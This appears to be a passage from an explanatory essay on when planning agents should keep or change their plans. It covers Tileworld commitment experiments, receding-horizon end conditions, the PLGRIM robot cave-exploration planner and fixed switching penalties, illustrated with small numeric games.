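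A route of ten moves, each taking one unit of time, shows the effect of planning time. If planning takes 1 unit, a bold agent that plans once arrives after 11 units, and a cautious one that plans before every move arrives after 20. If planning takes 4 units, they arrive after 14 and 50, and the hole may well have disappeared before the cautious agent gets there. If planning takes no time, both arrive after 10, and the cautious agent has the advantage of noticing when a hole disappears.

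In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack describes a later, larger experiment in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and scored more for tiles that matched the shape of the hole. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change in the world, running each combination 51 times. More committed agents generally scored higher. The most committed agent beat the least committed one by a statistically significant margin at every speed except the slowest and the fastest.

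As the speed of change increased, the advantage of commitment grew, peaked and then shrank, but it never became negative. Pollack attributes the rise to the growing number of options that the agent could save time by ignoring. At higher speeds, missing a good opportunity also did more harm, because the agent could complete so few tasks. Her results agree with Kinny and Georgeff's on the value of commitment, but she found no speed at which caution worked better. The two experiments used different versions of the world and somewhat different forms of filtering, which may explain the disagreement.

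Agents in Tileworld change their plans mainly because the world has changed, so the experiments measure how well they respond to those changes. To study limited foresight, an experimenter could freeze the world after the first plan and let the agent search again as it moves. Any change of plan would then come only from searching again, and the scores would show whether bold or cautious agents benefited from it.

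### Controllers that take account of the last plan

Engineers who use receding-horizon control can partly compensate for short foresight with an end condition, which restricts the controller to plans that finish, within its horizon, in a state where the system can safely remain. If the system is predictable, the rest of the old plan is always available at the next step and still ends safely, so the controller replaces it only with a plan that scores at least as high.

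Suppose the agents in the earlier games consider only plans that end the game within view. At step 0, the agent that can take 3 and then lose 10 rejects taking the 3, because the game would still be going on at the edge of its view. It plans to finish with nothing, and does. In the 5-or-8 game, the agent rejects waiting for the same reason and plans to take the 5. At step 1 it can see that waiting also ends the game, so it switches to the 8. The condition prevents the unexpected loss but still lets the agent switch to the unexpected gain. However, the agent's horizon must be long enough to reach a safe end, and in a long game there might be no plan that meets the condition.

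Robots have a further reason to avoid changing plans, because abrupt turns waste time and can make them fall over. *PLGRIM* (Kim, Bouman and colleagues, 2021) presents a planner for robots that explore unknown caves and replan as their maps improve. Before making a new plan, the robot scores the old one on the updated map and keeps the steps up to the point where the running total of rewards is highest. If the next four steps are now worth 3, 2, −6 and 1, the running totals are 3, 5, −1 and 0, so the robot keeps the first two steps and replans from there.

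In a lava tube in California, a four-legged robot using this planner steered back towards the middle of the tube after a new map showed that its path led into the wall. The planner also covered more ground in simulated caves and mazes than two other exploration methods. But those methods differed from it in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rule for keeping old plans contributed.

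This rule detects when an old plan has become worse, but it can miss a better option. In the 5-or-8 game, taking the 5 still looks worth 5 at step 1, so the agent would keep that step and never compare it with the 8. Kim and colleagues first state the problem as choosing the new plan and how much of the old one to keep jointly. Solving it that way would avoid this mistake, but they solve the two parts separately to save computation.

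An agent could instead compare the old and new plans and subtract a fixed penalty from the new one. The new plan's estimate should already include any time or fuel that switching uses. A larger penalty makes sense when the estimates are unreliable. Suppose the agent's estimate of each plan can be wrong by up to e. The estimated difference between two plans can then be wrong by up to 2e, so with a penalty of 2e the agent switches only if the new plan really is better. But it may also keep a plan that is worse by as much as 4e. In the 5-or-8 game, where the new plan gains 3, an agent that sets e at 1 subtracts 2 and still switches to the 8. An agent that sets e at 2 subtracts 4, keeps its plan, and gets 5 instead of 8.
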